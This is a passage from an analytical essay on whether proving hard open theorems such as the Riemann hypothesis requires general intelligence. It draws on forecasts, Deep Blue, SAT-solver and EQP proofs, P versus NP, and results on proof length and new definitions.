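The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The group surveyed in 2023 expected machines to solve one three years after outperforming people at every task. These forecasts can be consistent because no human worker can reliably solve such a problem, so a machine could outperform people at everything and still fail to solve one. Three years is also a small gap for this survey, in which the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task.

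The surveys show that researchers, taken together, thought hard mathematics was about as far off as human-level AI. Asked in the 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, with 91 answers. We would expect these results if researchers believed the generality claim, but also if they thought mathematics and general ability were separate and both very difficult.

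The Riemann proof came 24 years before the survey's predicted date for a machine to solve a long-standing problem. It may not meet the survey's exact wording, under which the machine had to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", because Alpöge had guided Claude through part of the work.

Forecasters who considered the Riemann hypothesis specifically also expected a longer wait. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the central estimate for a solution was in the 2040s in July 2026 and was still 2035 the week before the announcement. Zvi cautions that many forecasters there don't update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Häggström reports that Tao suggested 2050 a month before the proof. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance of a proof at only 0.05%.

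The creator of an online prediction market on superhuman mathematics wrote that, until recently, they would have called it "AGI-complete", meaning that no machine could do it without artificial general intelligence. They added that they would have to revise their views considerably if a system less generally intelligent than a person became a superhuman mathematician. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Yudkowsky, in the post that Zvi reproduces, says that for three decades a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

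### Narrower tasks or a changing definition

The failure of the chess prediction might mean that chess required less intelligence than people thought, or that people change their definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Shannon anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that if a machine could play chess skilfully, people would have to either accept that machines could think or narrow what they meant by thinking.

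Some people did replace chess with a different test of intelligence. In 1996 Hofstadter said he no longer considered chess as lofty as music or writing, which he said required a soul. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher who had worked on computer-written fiction, thought the true test was whether a machine could create. But in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) thought that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess was like denying that an aeroplane really flies. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a tremendous amount about a tiny area.

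If McDermott was right, Deep Blue was both intelligent and narrow, but only its narrowness bears on whether chess requires general intelligence. In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would also be able to do other things. Anyone could check this prediction, however they defined intelligence, and Deep Blue showed it was wrong because it could only play chess. So chess was narrower than Hofstadter had thought, even though some critics also changed their definitions of intelligence.

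Davis defended a different part of Hofstadter's view. He argued that Kasparov won the 1996 match because he could step back from the game, find Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis also allowed that a later program might overcome this advantage in chess, as Deep Blue did the following year. A player who can think abstractly could still adapt to far more situations than Deep Blue could, but that doesn't make abstract thinking necessary for chess.

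The creator of the prediction market had also been sure, until 2022, that common-sense reasoning and explaining jokes would require general intelligence. The systems that learned to explain jokes were large language models, which could do many other things too. Those predictions did not fail in the way the chess prediction did, so it would be wrong to assume that every task thought to require general intelligence will turn out to be narrow.

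After the Riemann proof, somebody suggested online that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, agreed but replied that it might be time to worry that radically better AI algorithms will also be easier to find than expected. Häggström, who quotes the exchange, considers the first suggestion mostly a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. A task can be easier to automate than people expected and still require a wide range of abilities.

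One has to look at what the successful machines can and can't do to find out whether a task is narrow. Deep Blue, whose victory the AI critic Gary Marcus has compared with the Riemann proof, could only play chess. Claude can also talk about poetry, and in that respect it is much closer than any chess engine to the program that Hofstadter imagined in 1979. This doesn't show that Claude needed such breadth to prove the theorem.

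## Searching for proofs without general ability

General ability is not logically necessary for proving theorems, because a program that checks every string of symbols in order of length will eventually reach any proof that exists. It can look for a disproof at the same time by checking whether each string proves the statement's negation.

Such a program might still run forever without finding a proof or a disproof. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer can generate a consistent list of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. But mathematicians using the same axioms couldn't settle those statements either, however intelligent they were.

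Checking every possible string for a proof would take too much computation. Most proofs of interesting theorems are much longer than 1,000 symbols, and a language with 50 symbols already has about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that lists programs instead of proofs. It runs all of them at once, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they produce. If some program can find proofs efficiently, Levin's search is slower than that program by only a constant factor. But the factor roughly doubles with every extra bit in that program's length, so for a program of just 1,000 bits it could be 10³⁰¹.

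### How good the guidance has to be

Most strings of symbols are gibberish, so real provers try only valid steps. Suppose a prover has 30 valid steps to choose from at each point and needs 40 steps for a proof. Trying all 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, sequences would take about 4 × 10⁴² years at a billion sequences a second. If the prover could identify the two plausible steps at each point, it would have only 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², sequences to try, and the search would take about 18 minutes.

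The guidance must leave very few plausible steps at each point. With three instead of two, the same search takes nearly 400 years. The guidance must also almost never discard the right step. If it keeps the right step 95% of the time, it keeps all 40 right steps only about 13% of the time. This matters less when a theorem has more than one proof, as most do, unless every proof depends on the same unlikely step.

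There is disagreement about where the guidance needed to solve hard problems can come from. Asvin G. (2026) argues in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that existing knowledge helps a solver ignore unpromising steps, but can't help if the step it needs is not among the choices. One of the essay's examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Someone who only tries arrangements learns almost nothing from each failure. The dominoes can't cover these squares, because each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. No way of ranking domino placements would lead to this argument, because colour isn't part of any placement.

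If all hard open problems were like this, premise 1 would be right, at least about the need for new abstractions. But guidance might also come from a programmer's simple rules, from training on other proofs, or from what a program learns from its own failed attempts. There may even be an algorithm so efficient that it needs no guidance.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel raised this last possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of length *n*. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article from 新智元, recounts his claim that if the machine needed only about *n* or *n*² steps, machines could completely take over mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. One could choose an *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to think about the problem further.

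Gödel's question is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook formulated in 1971. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the set of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking it takes seconds. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

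"Does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* symbols?" is an NP problem, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. With a fast algorithm for NP problems, a machine could therefore find the proof like this:

1. Ask whether the statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols.
2. If it does, ask whether any such proof begins with the first symbol in the language, then the second, and so on until the answer is yes.
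3. Keep that symbol and find the next one in the same way, until the proof is complete.

For a proof of a million symbols, in a language with 50 distinct symbols, this takes at most about 50 million questions. The machine never has to come up with a useful lemma, make a plan or understand the statement. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000 that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, because they could use the result to solve the other six problems.

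The joke assumes that the algorithm would be fast in practice. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would also prove that P = NP, but it would be too slow to use. Basu and Sabin similarly point out that a proof of P = NP could show that codes can be broken in theory without providing a practical way to break them.

A practical algorithm for finding short proofs would refute premise 1 as an account of what hard problems require, because it would solve them without anything recognisable as insight. But it would also solve many other kinds of problem. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of problems, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, are equivalent in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Finding short proofs is one of these problems.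 For example, one could use the algorithm to produce a school timetable by checking whether there is a short proof that some timetable meets all the requirements, then fixing one lesson at a time and checking again.

This is the best theoretical argument for a version of premise 2. A machine that could quickly find every short proof could also do any other task for which somebody could write down a quick test of success. But the argument doesn't apply to a prover that finds only some short proofs. Such a prover might solve many famous problems and still be no help to the school, because it fails on the long, unstructured statements that come from translating timetables into logic.

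### P versus NP in December 2026

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) mentions three proven barriers, each of which rules out a family of proof techniques. Maier also describes a public project in which 117 AI agents had proved 457 lemmas after about twenty hours without getting recognisably closer to an answer. P ≠ NP was not among the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, and Aaronson writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that this was "surely not for lack of trying".

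On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. The result is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the permanent is still the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. The determinant can be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's paper proves that for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table, the number of such operations needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

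This doesn't settle P versus NP, because real computers can examine individual bits as well as add and multiply, and nobody knows what shortcuts that might allow. It has no direct consequence for proof search either. It matters mainly as evidence about how soon someone might prove P ≠ NP, and experts disagree about that. Fortnow thinks an answer is "far out of reach for man or machine", and wrote on December 3 that nobody should expect one from AI soon.

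The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is more impressed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put the chance that P ≠ NP is true at 96%, up from 95% before the VP ≠ VNP proof. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), published the next day, he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He changed his mind partly because of an OpenAI proof that no algorithm can multiply large matrices as fast as many experts had hoped, a result he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Recent experience slightly supports Aaronson's view, since Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs for him within five years.

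A proof that P ≠ NP would not support the claim that solving hard open problems requires general ability. It would show that no algorithm can quickly find every short proof, but this limit would apply equally to general and narrow systems, since both run algorithms. Either kind of system could still be very good at proving the particular theorems that mathematicians care about.

### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

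The 3-SAT problem has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of an algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own algorithm ten days later. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the main part of its running time as 2 to the power of a constant times

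*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

As *n* grows, this exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but this happens extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent is still about two-thirds of *n* when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number.

One can translate the search for a proof of limited length into 3-SAT. Before October, the hypothesis was a reason to think that such searches must take exponential time in the worst case. That reason is gone, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences people had derived from the hypothesis could still be true.

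The new algorithm does not give a better way to find proofs. Translating a problem into 3-SAT can add enough variables to cancel the gain, and Fortnow explains that this is why the algorithm does not help find the shortest tour of a set of cities. He also reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that extends part of the gain to any problem whose solutions a machine can guess and check in *T* steps. For proofs of length *n*, however, the resulting upper bound on running time is worse than the bound for trying every proof if checking a proof takes even log *n* times as long as reading it.

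The algorithm offers no practical gain. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's settings that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. Fortnow says that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow says people can now often solve practical examples of problems like satisfiability, even though no known algorithm is fast on every example. A narrow program may therefore settle an open question without progress on P versus NP, and such programs have done so since the 1990s.

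### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow one to reorder and regroup the terms of a sum. The third, where n(*x*) means "not *x*", is

n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*

Every Boolean algebra obeys these equations. Robbins conjectured the converse, that any structure that obeys them is a Boolean algebra, but nobody could prove it. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading twentieth-century logicians, worked on the problem and gave it to his students.

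In October 1996 a program called EQP proved the conjecture. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had written the program to prove theorems about equations, and it could do nothing else. EQP takes two equations, looks for values of their variables that make one side of the first match part of the second, and replaces that part with the other side of the first. It adds the resulting equation to its list and can use it in later steps. The successful search took about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

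EQP used simple rules to guide its search. It gave priority to short equations and discarded any above a certain length. It also treated reorderings of the same sum as one expression, so it didn't have to derive each one separately.

McCune had to type in the three equations and do some experimenting to choose settings such as the length limit. Steve Winker had made a more important mathematical contribution years earlier by proving that an algebra obeying Robbins's equations must be Boolean if it contains two elements whose sum equals one of them, or whose sum has the same "not" as one of them. EQP only had to prove that such a pair always exists. No one had managed to prove that, but it was a much closer target than the original conjecture.

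### A SAT solver and the number 7,825

Three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to prove that no such colouring exists. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but not those up to 7,825.

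Their formula has a variable for each number that belongs to a triple, and the variable is true if the number is red. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, adds two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. There are about 9,500 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the formula starts with about 19,000 conditions. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible colourings, far too many to try them all.

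A modern SAT solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. If 3 and 4 are both red, for example, 5 has to be blue. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses led there and adds a condition that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. It chooses what to try next largely based on the contradictions it has already found in the same problem. It doesn't need training on other problems or knowledge of what the variables stand for.

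The problem was too large for one solver to handle directly. Heule, Kullmann and Marek first used a different kind of solver to divide it into about a million cases, by looking for variables whose values would most simplify the rest of the formula. They then gave each case to an ordinary solver. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked.

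People contributed the formula and several ways to make it easier to solve. For instance, swapping red and blue changes nothing, so they could fix the colour of one number and halve the work. They also designed rules for dividing up this particular problem, and said these rules were important to the result.

Heule went on to settle other questions with SAT solvers. In 2017 he found the fifth Schur number, which is the largest *n* for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to *n* with five colours without giving *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* the same colour. The answer is 160, and the proof takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the one for Pythagorean triples. In 2020 Joshua Brakensiek, Heule, John Mackey and David Narváez settled the last open case of Keller's conjecture. They proved that when identical cubes fill seven-dimensional space, two of them must share a complete face.

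### Whether the people who encoded the problem solved it

One objection is that these systems relied on the general ability of the people who prepared the problems. If a mathematician has to turn a question into a form that a narrow program can handle, the mathematician may have done the part that requires thought.

This argument isn't convincing for Pythagorean triples, because the formula only restates the question and a few lines of code can generate it. The formula doesn't explain why 7,825 is special. Writing it is like typing a conjecture into Lean, which doesn't prove the conjecture. Software can also do the translation. Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, automatically turns statements into SAT problems to look for finite counterexamples.

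The special rules for dividing up the problem are a more serious contribution, because the search might not have been feasible without them. But designing them took expertise in SAT solving and some experiments, rather than a new idea about Pythagorean triples. Programs can do part of this work by trying many solver settings and keeping the fastest.

The objection is much stronger for Keller's conjecture. There are infinitely many ways to fill space with cubes, so no direct translation gives a finite formula. In 1990 Keresztély Corrádi and Sándor Szabó restated the conjecture in terms of a finite network of points and lines, and later mathematicians worked out which networks would settle the seven-dimensional case. Mathematicians needed these results before they could use the SAT solver. For EQP, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between, because the encoding was trivial but Winker's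 theorem was not.

A language model could also do the encoding. That would remove the human but wouldn't necessarily answer the objection, because the system would then include a model that may itself have broad abilities.

The Pythagorean triples result is therefore the best counterexample here to the generality claim. A narrow program settled a question that had been open for decades, after a translation that required no mathematical insight. Someone who accepts the claim can reply that the problem was never hard in the relevant sense, since raw computation was enough. The reply has some merit, because far fewer people had worked on this problem than on the Riemann hypothesis. But anyone who makes it needs a way to recognise hard problems before they are solved. If "hard" just means that no narrow method works, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a future prover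 will be able to do.

### Which problems this kind of search can reach

SAT solvers can settle questions with finitely many cases, or questions that somebody has reduced to that form. They are especially useful for finding the exact point at which a pattern becomes unavoidable, as with 7,825. Programs like EQP can handle questions about infinitely many objects, but they do best when the axioms are few and short and a proof doesn't need very long expressions.

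Even within these areas, the computation needed can rise suddenly. Mathematicians found the fourth Schur number, 44, in the 1960s. The proof for the fifth takes up two petabytes. The sixth is at least 536, so finding it would involve colouring many more numbers, with one more colour to choose from for each, and no existing method comes close to doing this.

A problem like the Riemann hypothesis is harder for a SAT solver because it concerns infinitely many points, and checking finitely many can't prove it. A solver could instead search for a proof of a given length, which is a finite problem. But the formula would need variables for every symbol of the proof, and it would have nothing like the regular structure that a solver can exploit in the Pythagorean triples problem.

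The chessboard with missing corners shows that small problems can be difficult too. A SAT solver can solve the ordinary eight-by-eight board by working through the cases. On larger boards, the standard method provably takes exponentially longer, because the colouring argument can't be written briefly using the method's steps. This supports Asvin G.'s view that choosing better among the existing steps is sometimes not enough.

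In 2019 Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published another short proof, which doesn't use colouring and is much easier for a program to find. Two dominoes side by side cover the same two-by-two block whether both are horizontal or both are vertical. A solver can therefore ignore one of the two arrangements without missing a solution, and enough shortcuts of this kind rule out every covering. These shortcuts need a stronger rule of reasoning than the standard one, and people had to invent that rule. However, it isn't specific to dominoes or chessboards, so a programmer can add it once and use it on many other problems.

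## Inventing lemmas, definitions and theories

The best mathematical evidence for premise 1, that solving hard problems requires inventing abstractions, comes from theorems about the length of proofs. Logicians have found statements that have short proofs if new definitions or lemmas are allowed, but only impossibly long ones otherwise. However, a solver might be able to use existing abstractions instead of inventing new ones, and the AI proofs of 2026 suggest that existing abstractions can solve more than most mathematicians expected.

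### Pigeons and holes

If *n* + 1 pigeons go into *n* holes, at least two of them have to share. This is the pigeonhole principle, and it is obvious to anyone who can count. A program that handles only true-or-false variables needs it in another form. Number the pigeons from 0 to *n* and the holes from 1 to *n*, and let *x*(*p*, *h*) mean "pigeon *p* is in hole *h*". If every pigeon could have a hole of its own, two kinds of condition would hold:

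- Each pigeon is in some hole: *x*(*p*, 1) or *x*(*p*, 2) or … or *x*(*p*, *n*).
- No two pigeons *p* and *q* share a hole: not *x*(*p*, *h*), or not *x*(*q*, *h*).

With ten holes there are 561 conditions, and a proof of the principle must derive a contradiction from them. Resolution, the method behind ordinary SAT solvers, has one rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C".

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) gives the lower bound as *e* to the power of a constant times *n*. In their lecture notes *Computability and Complexity* (2023), Nordström and de Rezende summarize the result by saying that resolution "has no clue how to count". A resolution proof can reuse any of its lines, so the method already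 allows lemmas of a sort. But each line can only list alternatives about particular pigeons in particular holes, and no short list of that kind can express "at least seven holes are full".

Stephen Cook had found a way around this in 1976, by allowing the proof to define new variables. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, set out Cook's definition, which removes the last pigeon and the last hole:

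*x*′(*p*, *h*) is true exactly when *x*(*p*, *h*) is true, or *x*(*n*, *h*) and *x*(*p*, *n*) are both true

Here *p* runs from 0 to *n* − 1 and *h* from 1 to *n* − 1. A pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole the last pigeon left, and the others stay put. For example, with four pigeons and three holes, if pigeon 1 is in hole 3 and pigeon 3 is in hole 2, pigeon 1 moves to hole 2.

The new variables satisfy the same conditions as the old ones, with one pigeon and one hole fewer:

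- Each remaining pigeon has a hole. If it was not in hole *n*, it still has its old one. If it was in hole *n*, then pigeon *n* must have been somewhere else, and that place is now free.
- No two remaining pigeons share a hole. If neither moved, they would have been sharing already. If one moved into the other's hole, pigeon *n* would have been sharing that hole before. If both moved, both would have been in hole *n*.

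So if *n* + 1 pigeons could fit into *n* holes, *n* pigeons could fit into *n* − 1. Repeating this step leads to two pigeons in one hole, which directly contradicts the conditions. The number of lines each step adds grows as *n*³, so the length of the whole proof grows as *n*⁴. Grosof and colleagues shortened it to about 2.5*n*³ lines, or 2.5 million when *n* is 100. A proof that doubled in length with each extra hole would have more than 10³⁰ lines for the same *n*.

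Cook's definitions save so much space because each one builds on the last. Written out in full, *x*′ contains three occurrences of the original variables. Each variable for the next reduction contains nine, and with 100 holes the final one would contain 3⁹⁹, which is more than 10⁴⁷.

A proof can also be short without defining new variables. In *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss (1987) found short proofs in ordinary propositional logic, where a line can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Such formulas can express counting using only the original variables. A richer language doesn't always help, though. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) studies a version of resolution whose lines can also express whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. It proves that this system still has no short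 proofs for a version of the problem that writes each pigeon's hole number in binary. With 2³² holes, every proof has more than 10⁵⁵ lines.

### Proofs without lemmas

Proofs in pure logic never need lemmas. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can rewrite any such proof without them. This procedure is called cut elimination, after "cut", the rule for using a lemma. Every formula in the rewritten proof is a piece of the final statement, perhaps with different terms filled in, so a prover that looked only for proofs of this kind would never need an idea from outside the problem.

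But such proofs can be extremely long. Suppose that anyone who can reach one rung of an endless ladder can also reach the next. One could prove that it is possible to get from the ground to rung 2²⁰ by applying this fact 1,048,576 times. Or one could use just twenty short lemmas, first proving that it is possible to climb two rungs from anywhere, then using that lemma twice to prove that it is possible to climb four, and so on.

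A cleverer lemma reaches much higher rungs. A number *y* is called good if one can climb 2^*y* rungs from any rung. If *y* is good, so is *y* + 1, because climbing 2^*y* rungs twice is climbing 2^(*y*+1). So the good numbers also form a ladder, and about twenty more lemmas show that 2²⁰ is good, which lets the climber reach a rung whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Each further layer of lemmas adds another exponent.

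In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved that some families of statements have short proofs that use lemmas, while their shortest proofs without lemmas grow in length like a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has almost 20,000 digits. No computer could ever write out the lemma-free proofs for more than the first few statements in such a family.

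Gödel had announced a related result, the speed-up theorem, in 1936. It applies, for example, to a theory of whole numbers and a stronger theory that also covers sets of whole numbers. The theorem implies that, for any function a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some statements have proofs in both theories, but the length of the shortest proof in the weaker theory exceeds the function's value at the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one. Adding new kinds of object to a theory can therefore shorten a proof by more than any amount fixed in advance.

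### Why this does not prove the premise

All these theorems concern particular families of statements, and logicians designed some of those statements to show the effect. Nobody proved that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other famous problem, had no manageable proof using concepts already in the textbooks. Generations of experts had tried those concepts and failed, which made the suspicion reasonable, but their failure is evidence about what people can find rather than about which proofs exist.

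A definition also shortens a proof by the same amount whether the prover invented it or copied it from mathlib. Premise 1 requires the stronger claim that the solver has to invent the definition.

The theorems show that good definitions help, but not how hard they are to find. With ten holes, Cook's first step defines 90 new variables. A program that chose each definition separately from all those of the same shape would have about 10⁵²³ combinations to consider. But one short formula produces all 90, so a program that searched through short formulas would have far fewer candidates to try. Whether such a search is practical depends on the problem, but it doesn't obviously require general problem-solving ability.

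Some narrow programs already find short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Grosof and colleagues describe specialised solvers whose proofs grow as *n*³. One solver's proofs are about 3.3*n*³ lines long in the standard format, not much longer than the best that people have written by hand. People designed the reasoning rules that make this possible, as they did for the chessboard with missing corners. The solvers apply these rules without help. This is weaker than inventing a useful rule, but it is enough to avoid Haken's bound.

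### A definition that unlocked a conjecture

Human mathematicians often solve a problem by finding the right definition. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, described an example involving the *K*(π, 1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. A reflection group consists of the symmetries produced by a set of mirrors. The conjecture is roughly that if one removes all the mirrors from the surrounding space, the loops one can draw in what remains capture everything about its shape, with no higher-dimensional holes that loops would miss.

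Bessis proved it, and he gives most of the credit to divided Garside categories, a concept he had introduced in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. The preprint's main theorem took only a few pages once the definitions were right, and for the preliminaries he mostly took known papers and replaced their axioms with slightly more general ones. The difficult part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and finding a framework in which to state it. Bessis quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who had a similar experience with objects he calls diamonds. Scholze took months to find the name and another two or three years to write down the correct definition, which he found far harder than the proofs.

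These cases support premise 1, at least for people. But Bessis later discovered that his new concept was essentially equivalent to a construction already known in algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. He suspects that a good language model might have noticed the resemblance before he did. So the conjecture was open partly because nobody working on reflection groups knew that another field already had a tool for it. Recognising that the tool was relevant would still have been an achievement, but a different one from inventing it.

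Bessis calls the results that one could obtain by connecting existing ideas "the Overhang", and expects it to be enormous. A mathematician typically reads a few hundred of the millions of existing papers in a career, while a language model can train on nearly all of them.

Bessis also explains why mathematicians came to associate solving a great problem with inventing a concept. People find proving theorems so difficult that they could make progress only by patiently building concepts and getting used to them, so the solution to a big conjecture was reliable evidence of a new idea. He argues that this is no longer true for AI. He imagined a laboratory spending billions of dollars to produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came seven months later. It has 17 million lines, according to Romero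 (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Whether solving problems takes new concepts

In a March 2026 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao*, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis seemed to need new mathematics or a new connection. New mathematics would clearly require somebody to invent a concept, but a new connection might only borrow existing ones. Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis would be different from the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Mathematicians proved that theorem in the 1970s by having a computer check a large number of cases, and nobody has yet found a proof that explains it elegantly.

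Tao said that in top journal papers, existing methods usually solve about 80% of the problem and the authors have to invent a technique for the rest. In his experience, the AI tools of that time were good at trying standard methods but not at filling the gap. If most hard problems are like this, a machine that could only combine known techniques would get stuck on them. But Tao said nobody had the data to know how much applying every known technique to every open problem would achieve.

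In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people put too much emphasis on proof, and he ranks asking good questions and founding new fields above it. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would be useless without some way to pick the important ones. Ord also points out that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, the answer, so finding the question may be half the work or more.

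Ord thinks new fields matter even more, because they let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. Before probability theory, nobody could ask for the variance of a distribution. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved, fractal or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for about two thousand years. This suggests that the delay was not due to a lack of technical knowledge or an inability to follow a long argument.

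This ranking weakens the generality claim. An open problem is already precisely stated, so whoever posed it has done the part that Ord values most. If a machine never has to pose a question, then solving the problem is no evidence that it could. Someone who accepts premise 1 could reply that the machine does have to pose questions, since each lemma in a long proof begins as one. That is true, but a lemma has a definite purpose, so the machine can test its choice by trying to finish the proof, whereas a person founding a new field has no such test.

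The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar distinction. Benson-Tilsen would take a machine originating mathematical concepts as fairly strong evidence of general intelligence, but sees little such evidence in a machine proving new results. On this view, working through the consequences of existing ideas may yield a great deal. Benson-Tilsen adds that even "a new concept that mathematicians find interesting" could be too loose a test, because some such concepts might be easy to find. Benson-Tilsen would be more alarmed if mathematicians regularly took concepts from the models' reasoning and built further theory on them.

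Patel (2026) replied to Ord that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He accepts that AI has made more progress on finding proofs and counterexamples than on new theories. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, and he suggests it did so without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. If so, lacking those abilities does not limit AI much. Patel expects their absence to matter even less in AI research, where laboratories mostly care whether a method works and much of the progress of the last fifteen years has needed little new theory.

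Patel's reply is effective against anyone who thought that hard problems would stay out of reach until machines could invent theories, but it goes slightly beyond the evidence. Ord wrote only that there was very little evidence either way about whether AI had these abilities, while Patel treats them as absent. The systems may have some untested ability to form concepts, and finding out whether they used it requires looking at the proofs.

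### Old and new ideas in the 2026 proofs

The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026, because number theorists have worked through the argument. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis only rules out zeros in some fixed strip further to the right of that line. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł believes the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from it.

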